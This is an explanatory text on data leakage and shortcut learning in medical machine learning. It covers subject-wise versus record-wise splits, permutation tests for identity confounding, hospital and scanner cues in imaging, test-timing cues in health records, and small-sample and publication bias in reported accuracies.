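The last row of the table shows the results of applying the random-label test of Zhang and colleagues to patients. Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random diagnosis and used it for all eight of that person's slices. With the slice-level split, the networks still scored about 94% to 96% on test slices. With the real diagnoses, two of them had scored only 2 to 5 points higher, and the third slightly lower.

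Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily under the subject-wise split. ResNet-18, for example, scored 100% on its training slices from OASIS and 69% on the test slices. Better training might have raised the test score and narrowed the gap between the two splits. Inadequate training can't explain the result with random diagnoses, though, where no method could do better than about 50% on new people.

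The same comparison casts doubt on published results. Hon and Khan had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS, using a VGG16 network and a slice-level split. Yagis and colleagues got about 66% from their two VGG16 networks when no person was in both sets. They also list nine studies of Alzheimer's disease or milder memory impairment with clear leakage of this kind. Those studies had between 36 and 1,820 participants, and all reported accuracies above 90%.

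### Recovering a diagnosis from identity alone

High accuracy when diagnoses are assigned at random is indirect evidence that a model recognises people. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, tested this directly with EEG recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They cut the recordings into 8,267 two-second segments and, for each segment, calculated the strength of brain activity in several frequency bands.

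The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the 63 people a segment came from, without giving it any diagnoses. They then converted its guesses into diagnoses by looking up whether each person was depressed. Averaged over each person's segments, these diagnoses separated depressed from healthy people perfectly (AUC 1.000). A model trained on the diagnoses, with a record-wise split, had an AUC of 0.9996 per segment and 1.000 per person. Recognising people was therefore enough to explain the second model's performance.

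With a subject-wise split, the same kind of model still had an AUC of 0.939 per segment and 0.959 per person, so something in the recordings distinguished depressed people who were not in the training data. It may not have been depression itself, since the two groups could have differed in other ways, including how staff made the recordings.

A similar experiment with Alzheimer's disease had a different result. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a published network on EEG segments from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's and 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% with a record-wise split and 53.0% with a subject-wise split, which was indistinguishable from guessing. Record-wise accuracy was nearly perfect in both studies, but only the recordings in the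 first study supported good predictions for new people. Developers therefore can't use a record-wise score to tell whether a model will work on new people.

The size of the drop also depends on the model. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports that, in a group of 121 children, older methods with hand-designed features lost more than 24 points of accuracy under a subject-wise split. A compact neural network still classified 72.7% of cases correctly.

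Record-wise scores can also look more reliable than they are because they vary little between repeats. In the depression study, the AUC on single segments had a standard deviation of 0.0004 over ten repeats with the record-wise split and 0.045 with the subject-wise split. Ugail and colleagues attribute the tiny variation to how easily a model recognises a person it has seen in training.

Testing on later recordings of the same people does not solve the problem. In another of the datasets, 15 people had EEGs on four days spread over more than six months. Differences between people accounted for 70.2% of the variation in the EEG features, and differences between sessions for 2.4%. A classifier trained on day 1 to recognise the 15 people identified them with 75.0% accuracy on day 200, compared with 6.7% for guessing. A hospital that trained a model on patients' first visits and tested it on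 their second visits would therefore still be testing, in part, whether the model recognised the patients.

### A permutation test for identity confounding

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, turned the idea of random diagnoses into a general test. It works with any type of model and any measure of performance:

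1. Divide the records into a training set and a test set with a record-wise split.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between patients as blocks, so that all the records of one patient receive the same new diagnosis.
3. Train a new model on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score it on the test records, using the shuffled diagnoses as the right answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and collect the scores.

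The paper's small illustration has four patients with a disease and four without it, each with two records. One shuffle relabels patients 2 and 3 as healthy and patients 5 and 8 as ill, while the other four keep their diagnoses. Each patient has one record in the training set and one in the test set, both labelled with the shuffled diagnosis. The shuffle breaks the data's link to the disease but preserves its link to the person.

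If the model can't recognise patients, the shuffled scores will centre on an AUC of 0.5. A centre well above that indicates identity confounding. The researchers then compare the shuffled scores with the score from the real diagnoses:

p = number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score / number of shuffles.

A small p means that the model learned something about the disease in addition to recognising patients.

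*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports one application in detail. It used smartphone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, matched by age and each with at least 100 recordings. A model trained on voice recordings had an AUC of 0.952 with a record-wise split, which would normally be excellent, but the median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954 (p = 0.58). The model had learned to recognise the 22 men's voices and showed no sign of having learned anything about Parkinson's.

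In a second task, participants tapped on the phone's screen. The shuffled scores were again far above 0.5, but the real score was higher than nearly all of them (p = 0.014). This model recognised people and also detected something related to the disease.

The shuffled scores fell when the researchers used larger groups, of up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. They attribute this to more people being harder to tell apart. The larger groups included people with as few as ten recordings, which probably also made individuals harder to recognise.

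*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to movement. The researchers recorded 1,600 movements in which 20 children with autism and 20 without it reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to someone. With a record-wise split, a classifier diagnosed all 40 children correctly, even when its training data came from only four children. Another classifier identified the individual children perfectly from their movements.

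Shuffling the diagnoses as blocks gave record-wise accuracies that were all above 50%, and the real accuracy of 100% was not significantly higher (p = 0.17). With a subject-wise split, the shuffled accuracies centred on about 50%, and the real accuracy of 75% was significantly higher (p = 0.01). So the movements did contain information about autism, which the record-wise test had not detected. This is probably because a model that can score 100% by recognising children cannot score higher by also detecting autism. A large p-value in a record-wise test is therefore weak evidence that the disease signal is absent.

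The test also requires every patient to have a single diagnosis. A patient whose disease progresses from mild to severe has records with both labels, so there is no single label to shuffle as a block. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a more restricted shuffle might work, but leave it to future research.

Leakage can still occur in such data. Brookshire and colleagues also trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in 14 patients, all of whom had segments with and without a seizure. Accuracy was 79.1% with a record-wise split and 65.1% with a subject-wise split. This drop was much smaller than in the Alzheimer's experiment, as one would expect when a network cannot predict the label from the patient's identity alone. The network may still have learned how seizures looked in the particular patients it was trained on.

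Training time can make repeated shuffling impractical for large networks. Yagis and colleagues report that one of their VGG16 networks took about 34 hours to train on data from 200 people. At that speed, 1,000 shuffles would take nearly four years on one machine. A single run with random diagnoses, like theirs, takes far less time and can reveal strong identity confounding, but it can't provide a p-value.

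### Objections to the subject-wise split

Saeb and colleagues recommended the subject-wise split for diagnostic models in 2017. Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He accepted that identity confounding is real but denied that a subject-wise split corrects it.

Cross-validation assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. If each person's records form a separate cluster, holding out a person removes their whole cluster from the training data, and the test data no longer resemble the training data. Suppose only one patient in a small Parkinson's study has a certain kind of vocal tremor. When the researchers hold her out, the model trains on no examples of that tremor and will probably fail on her. On this account, the low subject-wise score reflects underfitting,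 meaning the model has missed part of the real pattern, and the high record-wise score need not come from recognising people. Little added that clustering does not make records depend on one another. In a simple model where each record varies independently around its owner's average, a record-wise split satisfies the usual assumptions.

Saeb and colleagues replied that the right split depends on how doctors will use the model. A diagnostic model has to work on new patients, so it should be tested on people who were not in its training data. They pointed out that with a record-wise split and a small dataset, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their argument also answers the tremor example. If a study includes only one patient with a certain tremor, the model will have no other example to learn from when that patient is in the test set. It would have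 the same problem with the next such patient in the clinic if it had not been trained on that tremor, so the subject-wise score is right to include the failure.

Later evidence also suggests that underfitting is not the full explanation. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated the kind of data that Little had described, with 20 people whose records each varied independently around that person's average. Nothing in the data was related to the disease, yet a record-wise split gave an AUC of 0.89, so independent records do not prevent identity confounding. Underfitting also can't explain why models score well on shuffled diagnoses, since shuffling leaves no pattern of disease to miss.

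In the autism study, Cavallo and colleagues used each type of split to choose the classifier's settings, then tested the resulting classifiers on children they had held out completely. Settings chosen with a record-wise split gave 58% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance, while settings chosen with a subject-wise split gave 75%. A record-wise split can therefore inflate a model's score and also lead developers to choose a worse model.

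*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) reanalysed the Parkinson's voice recordings that Little had used as an example. The dataset has 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, and the task is to predict how severe the disease is. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average severity for everyone. The model's R² was 0.105 with a record-wise split and −0.037 with a subject-wise split, so on new patients it did slightly worse than predicting the average. The gap between the two splits remained with a more flexible type of model. This makes it unlikely that the original model was merely too simple, but 42 patients may still have been too few to show how voices vary with severity.

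Little's other criticisms hold up better. Subject-wise scores can vary widely when there are few people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a simulated example with 30 people and 20 EEG segments each. Accuracy was 97.0% with a record-wise split and 71.0% when holding out one person at a time, but in the latter case it ranged from 50% to 95% for individual people. Little also noted that a subject-wise split does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age, and it will do equally well on new people who differ in the same way.

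Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer, argued that the purpose of the model should determine the split. If a model will diagnose new patients, researchers should hold out all the records of some people, preferably 10% to 20% of the data at a time, because a test set of one person gives a poor measure of error. A model that predicts how a known patient's disease will progress can legitimately use that patient's earlier records, so researchers should hold out later ones. Saeb and colleagues agreed, but noted that a random record-wise split is wrong even for this purpose, because it lets the model use a patient's future records to predict earlier ones.

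### Near-duplicates and other hidden links

A subject-wise split works only if the patient labels are correct and patients are the only link between records. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence-driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a "doppelgänger problem", in which test records are nearly identical to training records even though the two sets appear independent. This could happen if a merged dataset contains the same scan under two patient numbers. The paper's example is a well-known model that predicted mutations in lung cancer from microscope images of tissue. Later analyses suggested it may have exploited confounds or duplicate samples in the training and test sets.

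Developers can also create near-duplicates. They often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones. Yagis and colleagues warn that if developers do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of one image can end up in both. This can cause leakage even when each patient has only one scan.

Near-duplicates make a test set too easy, which can reverse a comparison between two models. Khang and colleagues give a hypothetical example:

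| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |
| Method B | 99 of 100 (99%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 639 of 1,000 (63.9%) |

Method B is better on both easy and hard cases, but method A appears much better overall because its test set contains mostly easy cases. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for each. For medical images, one could group the test images by how closely each resembles its nearest training image. If accuracy is high only for the closest matches, it probably comes from memorisation.

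Training and test sets can also share something other than patients. In many EEG studies of emotion, all participants watch the same videos, and each recording is labelled with the emotion assigned to the video. A model can then succeed on new people by recognising which video they were watching. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) tested several published classifiers on new people watching new videos. The classifiers' accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower than when only the people were new. These models did not diagnose disease, but the same error could affect any medical dataset whose labels depend on a task or stimulus that participants share.

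### How common the error is

Surveys of several fields found that record-wise splits were common. Saeb and colleagues found them in 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEGs, and only 17 clearly avoided record-wise splits. They counted a study as record-wise if it cut recordings into segments and did not mention keeping each participant's segments in the same set, so some of the others may have split the data correctly without reporting it.

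Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and grouped them by their risk of leakage:

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: confirmed subject-wise split | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% |
| Moderate: unclear description | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% |
| High: clear or probable leakage | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% |

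Reported accuracies were at most 90% in the low-risk group and at least 95% in the high-risk group. We would expect this gap if leakage inflates accuracy, but the groups also differed in their patients, data and methods. The high-risk group was small and included studies with other faults, such as having no held-out data. The reviewers also used risk categories of their own that nobody has validated. The comparison by Yagis and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed only how the data were split.

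Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The first figure represents two of only three studies, so it is weak evidence of how common the error used to be. The reported rise in subject-wise splitting, from 33.3% to 71.4% of studies, relies on the same small early sample. Even in the later period, more than a quarter of the studies had not clearly kept training and test patients separate.

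## Cues from hospitals, scanners and treatment

A subject-wise split exposes models that recognise individual patients, but not models that rely on features different patients share, such as the scanner or ward. Those features usually predict the diagnosis as well in the test set as in the training set.

*RoentMod*, a paper on artificially edited chest radiographs, lists several established causes of such shortcuts: differences between institutions and care settings, patient attributes such as age, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers. These and other cues can be sorted by where they arise:

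| Origin | Examples | How the cue becomes linked to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Scanner, image contrast, tissue stain, printed text | Ill and healthy people come from different hospitals or archives |
| Care | Portable machines, tubes, urgent orders, repeated blood tests | Staff act differently because a patient is sicker or a doctor suspects the disease |
| Patient characteristics | Age, sex, body size, ancestry | The disease is more common in some people, or the study recruited different people for each group |

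A single cue can reflect both how an image was acquired and how ill the patient was. Patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department have their radiographs taken in bed with a portable machine, which changes how the image looks. A network can then associate the look of a bedside image with serious disease.

A cue's origin affects how long it stays useful. Some links between scanner and diagnosis arise from how hospitals care for patients, and these last only while staff keep to the same routines. Others arise from how researchers assembled the dataset and may not exist in any hospital.

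### COVID-19 radiographs from one source and from several

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to diagnose the infection from chest radiographs and reported accuracies well over 90%. Large hospital collections with both infected and uninfected patients were scarce, so researchers often combined public datasets. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested how this affected five of the proposed networks. They trained four on both single-source and combined data, but the fifth, COVID-Net, was available only in a version already trained on the combined data.

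The single-source dataset came from one image bank covering 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain. Each radiograph had a laboratory test for the virus from the same day, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The combined dataset merged six public collections, with all the uninfected patients coming from one collection and all the infected patients from the other five. Each test set had 300 radiographs of infected patients and 300 of uninfected patients.

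The researchers measured precision, the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are correct, and recall, the share of infected patients it finds. Guessing would give a precision of about 0.5 on these test sets. The ranges show how results varied across the different networks.

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | Single source | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
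| Single source | Combined | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Combined | Combined | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Combined | Single source | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |

The networks trained on a single source were mediocre but did about equally well on both test sets. Those trained on combined data were almost never wrong when they diagnosed COVID-19 in the internal test, but they did little better than guessing on the Valencian patients.

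The combined data may have contained easier cases. The Valencian dataset probably included people with mild infections and no visible signs in the lungs, which would lower any network's score. To separate the two explanations, Dhont and colleagues made two more datasets by swapping the groups. One had infected patients from Valencia and uninfected patients from the public collections, and the other had the reverse. Networks trained and tested on the same mixture had precision of at least 0.94 and recall of at least 0.84.

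The researchers then tested each network on the opposite mixture. Networks trained on uninfected Valencian patients found only 4% to 8% of the infected ones. Networks trained on infected Valencian patients had a precision of 0.30 to 0.44 and a recall of 0.42 to 0.80, which implies that they diagnosed COVID-19 in more than 90% of the uninfected Valencian radiographs. Easier cases can't explain why the networks did worse than guessing, but learning to recognise the source of the radiographs would.

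When the researchers blanked out everything outside the lungs before training, networks trained on the combined data still had an internal precision of 0.95 to 0.98 and still did badly on the Valencian patients. Printed text and symbols were therefore not the main cue. The remaining cue was probably the overall contrast or noise of the images, even though the researchers had standardised image size and brightness.

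Even the steadier networks were often influenced most by parts of the image outside the lungs. With those areas blanked out, they still found fewer than 70% of infected patients in the cross-dataset test.

### How a second dataset can create the shortcut

When all the patients come from one source, a model can't use the source to predict the diagnosis. Adding a second source makes this possible if the disease is more common in one than in the other.

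In a hypothetical example, a hospital has scans of 60 patients with a disease and 40 without it. To enlarge the dataset, the developers add 200 scans of healthy people from a public archive. A rule that gives every hospital scan the same high score and every archive scan a low one then has an AUC of 0.92, because it ranks each patient with the disease above the 200 people from the archive and ties them with the 40 hospital patients without the disease.

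That rule misclassifies only those 40 people, so a large model could, on Sagawa and colleagues' account, rely on it rather than on a sign of disease with more exceptions. If the developers had used only ill patients from the hospital and only healthy people from the archive, the source rule would have had no exceptions, as in the combined COVID-19 dataset.

More scans of the same kind would not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the general point that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning. If the developers had instead added 120 people with the disease and 80 without it, 60% of the people from each source would have had the disease, and the source rule's AUC would have been 0.5. Developers often can't do this, since they usually look for more data because they have too few people in one group.

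### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Pathologists examine tumours in thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, one blue-purple and one pink. Laboratories preserve the tissue in different ways, stain it for different lengths of time and use different scanners, so their images can look clearly different. In sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one Dutch hospital is markedly more purple than tissue from another.

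Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive. They used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The networks' average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of slides averaged only 0.623, so differences between the sites' patients are unlikely to explain the result. Standardising the slides' colours still left the AUC above 0.850 for every cancer.

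Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and their tumours, once with ordinary cross-validation, which let slides from one site appear in both training and test data, and once with each site's slides confined to one or the other. Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted with ordinary cross-validation.

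The loss was small or absent for most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. It was much larger for the ancestry of breast cancer patients, where the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network could have inferred ancestry from the way each hospital stained its slides.

The University of Chicago provided a more direct check because it was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than networks that had never seen the site's slides. However, this comparison included only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

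Some of the other drops in score may have different causes. Several of the genetic changes were rare, so their scores could have fallen by chance. Keeping sites apart can also hide a real biological association that is present at only one site.

Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many slides without diagnoses, and adapt it to a smaller dataset. These models still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that their representations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When a model built on them misclassified a cancer, the error could be traced to images of other cancers from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy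 for all but one of the ten models. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 models and found robustness problems in all of them.

A model can hold information about a hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether the information affects diagnoses when the training data link hospital and disease. They used six foundation models and four small datasets of 204 to 626 slides, each from two centres. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which for two centres and two diagnoses is

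V = √(χ² / M),

where M is the number of training slides. To get χ², one takes each of the four combinations of centre and diagnosis, squares the difference between its actual count and the count expected if centre and diagnosis were unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the four results. V is 0 when there is no link and 1 when each centre supplies only one diagnosis. The enlarged dataset in the invented example has χ² = 150 and M = 300, so V is 0.71.

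Carretero and colleagues raised V, the strength of the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, keeping the number of training slides fixed. In the test data, centre and diagnosis were always unrelated. Accuracy generally fell as V rose, substantially for most models. Two models trained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset even when the link was strong. A standard statistical correction for centre differences lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

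*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer. The code alone therefore identifies the cancer type. A model trained on this archive to tell cancers apart could do so partly by recognising where the slides came from.

### Hip fractures and hospital routines

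Shortcuts can also arise within a single health system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,557 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai system in New York. About 3% of the radiographs showed a fracture. They split the data by patient and used a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

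The model predicted fracture from the image alone with an AUC of 0.78. The same method identified the scanner model, with an AUC of 1.00, and orders that a doctor had marked as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. A model given only hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the result.

To find out how much the image model depended on such cues, the researchers changed the test set. For each radiograph with a fracture, they picked one without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on chosen variables. The model's AUC was

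- 0.77 when they picked the comparison radiographs at random;
- 0.76 when they matched age and sex;
- 0.67 when they also matched body mass index, pain and recent falls;
- 0.52 when they matched the hospital-process variables as well.

The last result is indistinguishable from guessing. The model had apparently used patients' characteristics and how the hospital had handled them to predict who was likely to have a fracture, without detecting the fracture itself. Matching patients only on age and sex would not have revealed this.

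The model was unlikely to detect a fine fracture line, because the researchers had shrunk each radiograph to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, and only 572 of the training radiographs showed a fracture. They also applied the matching test to an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, and a first step that cropped the image to the hip joint and kept more detail. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, so the model may have used cues that the test did not cover. Even so, the result suggests that matching does not by itself greatly reduce a good model's score.

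### The timing of laboratory tests

Patient records contain similar cues, because a test result exists only if a doctor decided to order the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well test results and test orders predicted three-year survival, using records from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each type of test, one model used the result and another used the timing of the test: the hour, the day of the week and, for repeated tests, the interval since the previous one. Both models also included age, sex and race.

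Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests where either was useful. For example, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count at 4 pm were more likely to survive for three years (93.0% if the count was low, 91.4% if it was high) than patients with a normal count at 4 am (85.4%). They explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

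For 22 of the 272 tests in the full study, patients who had the test were more likely to survive than those who did not. Many of these were tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

Hospitals often collect blood early so that results are ready for the morning round, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes. A 4 am test may therefore indicate only that someone is an inpatient. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of a test and survival. If a hospital moved its routine blood collection to 7 am, a model that relied on the hour could become less accurate even if its patients' health stayed the same.

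The amount of data in a patient's record is also a cue to how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in a severe health category had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest category. Researchers who include only patients with plenty of results will therefore have a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

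The Boston models were deliberately simple, and their data are now two decades old. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which of 162 complications would appear in a patient's record within two years. The training data were 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) or ovarian cancer.

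The full model had an average AUC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered had an AUC of 0.649, almost two-thirds of the way from guessing (an AUC of 0.5) to the full model's performance. The test results themselves added a good deal, unlike in many of the Boston comparisons. One possible reason is that the researchers filled in missing values, so the full model's input did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day.

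### When such a cue is legitimate

Lübberstedt and colleagues regard the timing of tests as part of the signal. Agniel and colleagues also argue that this timing can be useful if researchers model it explicitly, because it reflects a doctor's judgement that may appear nowhere else in the data. A hospital estimating how many of its inpatients will need intensive care has good reason to use every sign that its staff are worried.

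The same cue is much less useful for deciding which patients doctors should worry about. A warning based on the doctors' own urgent order gives them no new information. The cue is also missing for patients whose illness nobody has noticed, who would benefit most from a warning.

A model that relies on signs of treatment can miss untreated patients. For example, if 80 of a hospital's 100 patients with a bloodstream infection are already taking an antibiotic when the model makes its prediction, a model that detects only the antibiotic will find those 80 and miss the other 20. Similarly, a model that detects only chest drains on radiographs can mislead developers into thinking it recognises collapsed lungs. Antibiotic use could still help the hospital predict how long its current patients will stay. But if a doctor prescribed the antibiotic after the time at which the model is supposed to make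 its prediction, using it would be data leakage whatever the purpose.

Developers can check part of this by leaving a gap between the data and the event. Tests taken just before a diagnosis may belong to the investigation that led to it, so Lübberstedt and colleagues repeated their evaluation, excluding complications recorded in the first 90 days after the tests. The AUC fell by at most 0.062 in each of eight groups of complications. The model's predictions therefore did not depend only on investigations already under way, although a doctor's concern can begin more than 90 days before a diagnosis.

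Whether these cues are a problem also depends on who will use the output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a model working on its own may benefit from patient and process cues, whether or not anyone knows it is using them. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with the patient's history needs to know which cues the model used. If the score already reflects the patient's age, a radiologist who adjusts it for age will count the same evidence twice.

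The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's score with patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient variables alone. The double counting therefore reduced the benefit of the image model but did not eliminate it.

Age and other patient characteristics are harder to classify as shortcuts than a scanner is. Hip fractures are more common in older people, so using age to estimate risk is reasonable, but age can't show whether a particular bone is broken. Using ancestry inferred from a stain is harder to defend. Howard and colleagues note that women of African ancestry with breast cancer have worse outcomes, which may be partly due to delayed or inadequate treatment. If a model predicted survival by recognising hospitals that serve more of these women, its estimates of how dangerous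 their tumours are could reflect unequal care.

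## What accuracy on new patients and new hospitals shows

A test score has random error and can also be biased. Keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set removes one source of bias, but a model can still do well on a small test set by luck, or because its developers tried many versions and reported the best.

### Luck and selection in small test sets

Suppose a model diagnoses 28 of 34 new patients correctly, an accuracy of 82%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in which patients were tested, runs from about 66% to 92%, so the model could be mediocre or excellent. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many patients.

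*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 48 versions of a model had to detect major depression from brain scans. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100 people, and from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20. Some of this variation came from differences between the versions, but the same 48 were used in both cases, so the wider range must come mainly from the smaller test sets.

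A developer who tries many models and picks the best score can turn this random error into a bias. If 20 independent models guess on 34 patients, each gets 17 right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The best score is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or 22.4 patients (66%). With 340 patients, it would be only about 55%. Real models resemble one another more than independent guesses do, so trying 20 of them usually inflates the best score by less.

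Selection also occurs within a single model, when developers choose its inputs and settings. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) simulated people with 50 random measurements each and divided them arbitrarily into two groups, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They used everyone's data to choose the most useful measurements and tune the model before running ordinary cross-validation. The measured accuracy was far above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 people, because the people in each test fold had already influenced the choice of measurements, a form of data leakage.

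Nested cross-validation prevents this by repeating every choice without the test patients:

1. Set aside one-tenth of the patients.
2. Choose the measurements and settings using only the other nine-tenths, with a second cross-validation inside that group.
3. Train the model on the nine-tenths and test it on the patients set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other tenths, making all the choices again each time, and average the scores.

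In the simulation, nested cross-validation gave an accuracy of about 50% at every sample size. Choosing measurements on the full dataset caused much more bias than tuning settings on it. When Vabalas and colleagues added a real difference between the groups, the nested accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people. Ordinary cross-validation often gave 100% with fewer than 60 people.

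Nested cross-validation does not reduce the random error of a small dataset. It also does not prevent selection if a team runs it on 20 methods and reports only the best one. Results from different folds are not independent, because a patient tested in one fold helps to train the model in the others. Little and colleagues warn against pooling these results as if they came from one large test set. The method is also uncommon in some fields. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas* reviewed 55 papers on tumour scans, and only five used it.

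### Why larger studies report lower accuracy

Smaller studies often report higher accuracy than larger ones, even though a model with more patients to learn from should be at least as accurate as one with fewer. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants per study. Accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

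Research on detecting dementia and milder cognitive impairment from speech has the same pattern. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues analysed 59 classifiers from three reviews. Reported accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of sample size, or about 9 points for a tenfold increase in sample size if this is the natural logarithm, as is usual.

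Leakage can produce this pattern because it often inflates accuracy most in small studies, as Yagis and colleagues found when they compared brain scans from 34 and 200 people. Leakage is also common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Choosing the best of many models has a similar effect, since the best score exceeds the true accuracy by more when the test set is small.

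Publication bias can have the same effect even if every team tests its model correctly. Suppose many teams build models with a true accuracy of 65%, and journals accept only results of at least 75%. With 40 test patients, about one team in eight would reach 75% by luck, and those teams would report an average of 77%. With 400 test patients, fewer than one team in 10,000 would reach it. If journals also accept large studies because of their size, published small studies will report about 77% on average and large ones about 65%.

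Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, combined these effects in one equation:

reported accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + random error.

Here n is the sample size and A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. The second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as n grows, because models learn more from larger samples. The third term is the inflation in accuracy from overfitting to the test data. The random error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Teams publish only results above some threshold.

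In one of the paper's simulations, A is 0.75, α is −0.75, β is −0.57 and ζ is 0.85. As the number of people increases from 100 to 1,000, true accuracy rises from 69.6% to 73.5%, but average reported accuracy falls from 78.1% to 76.2%, even without publication bias.

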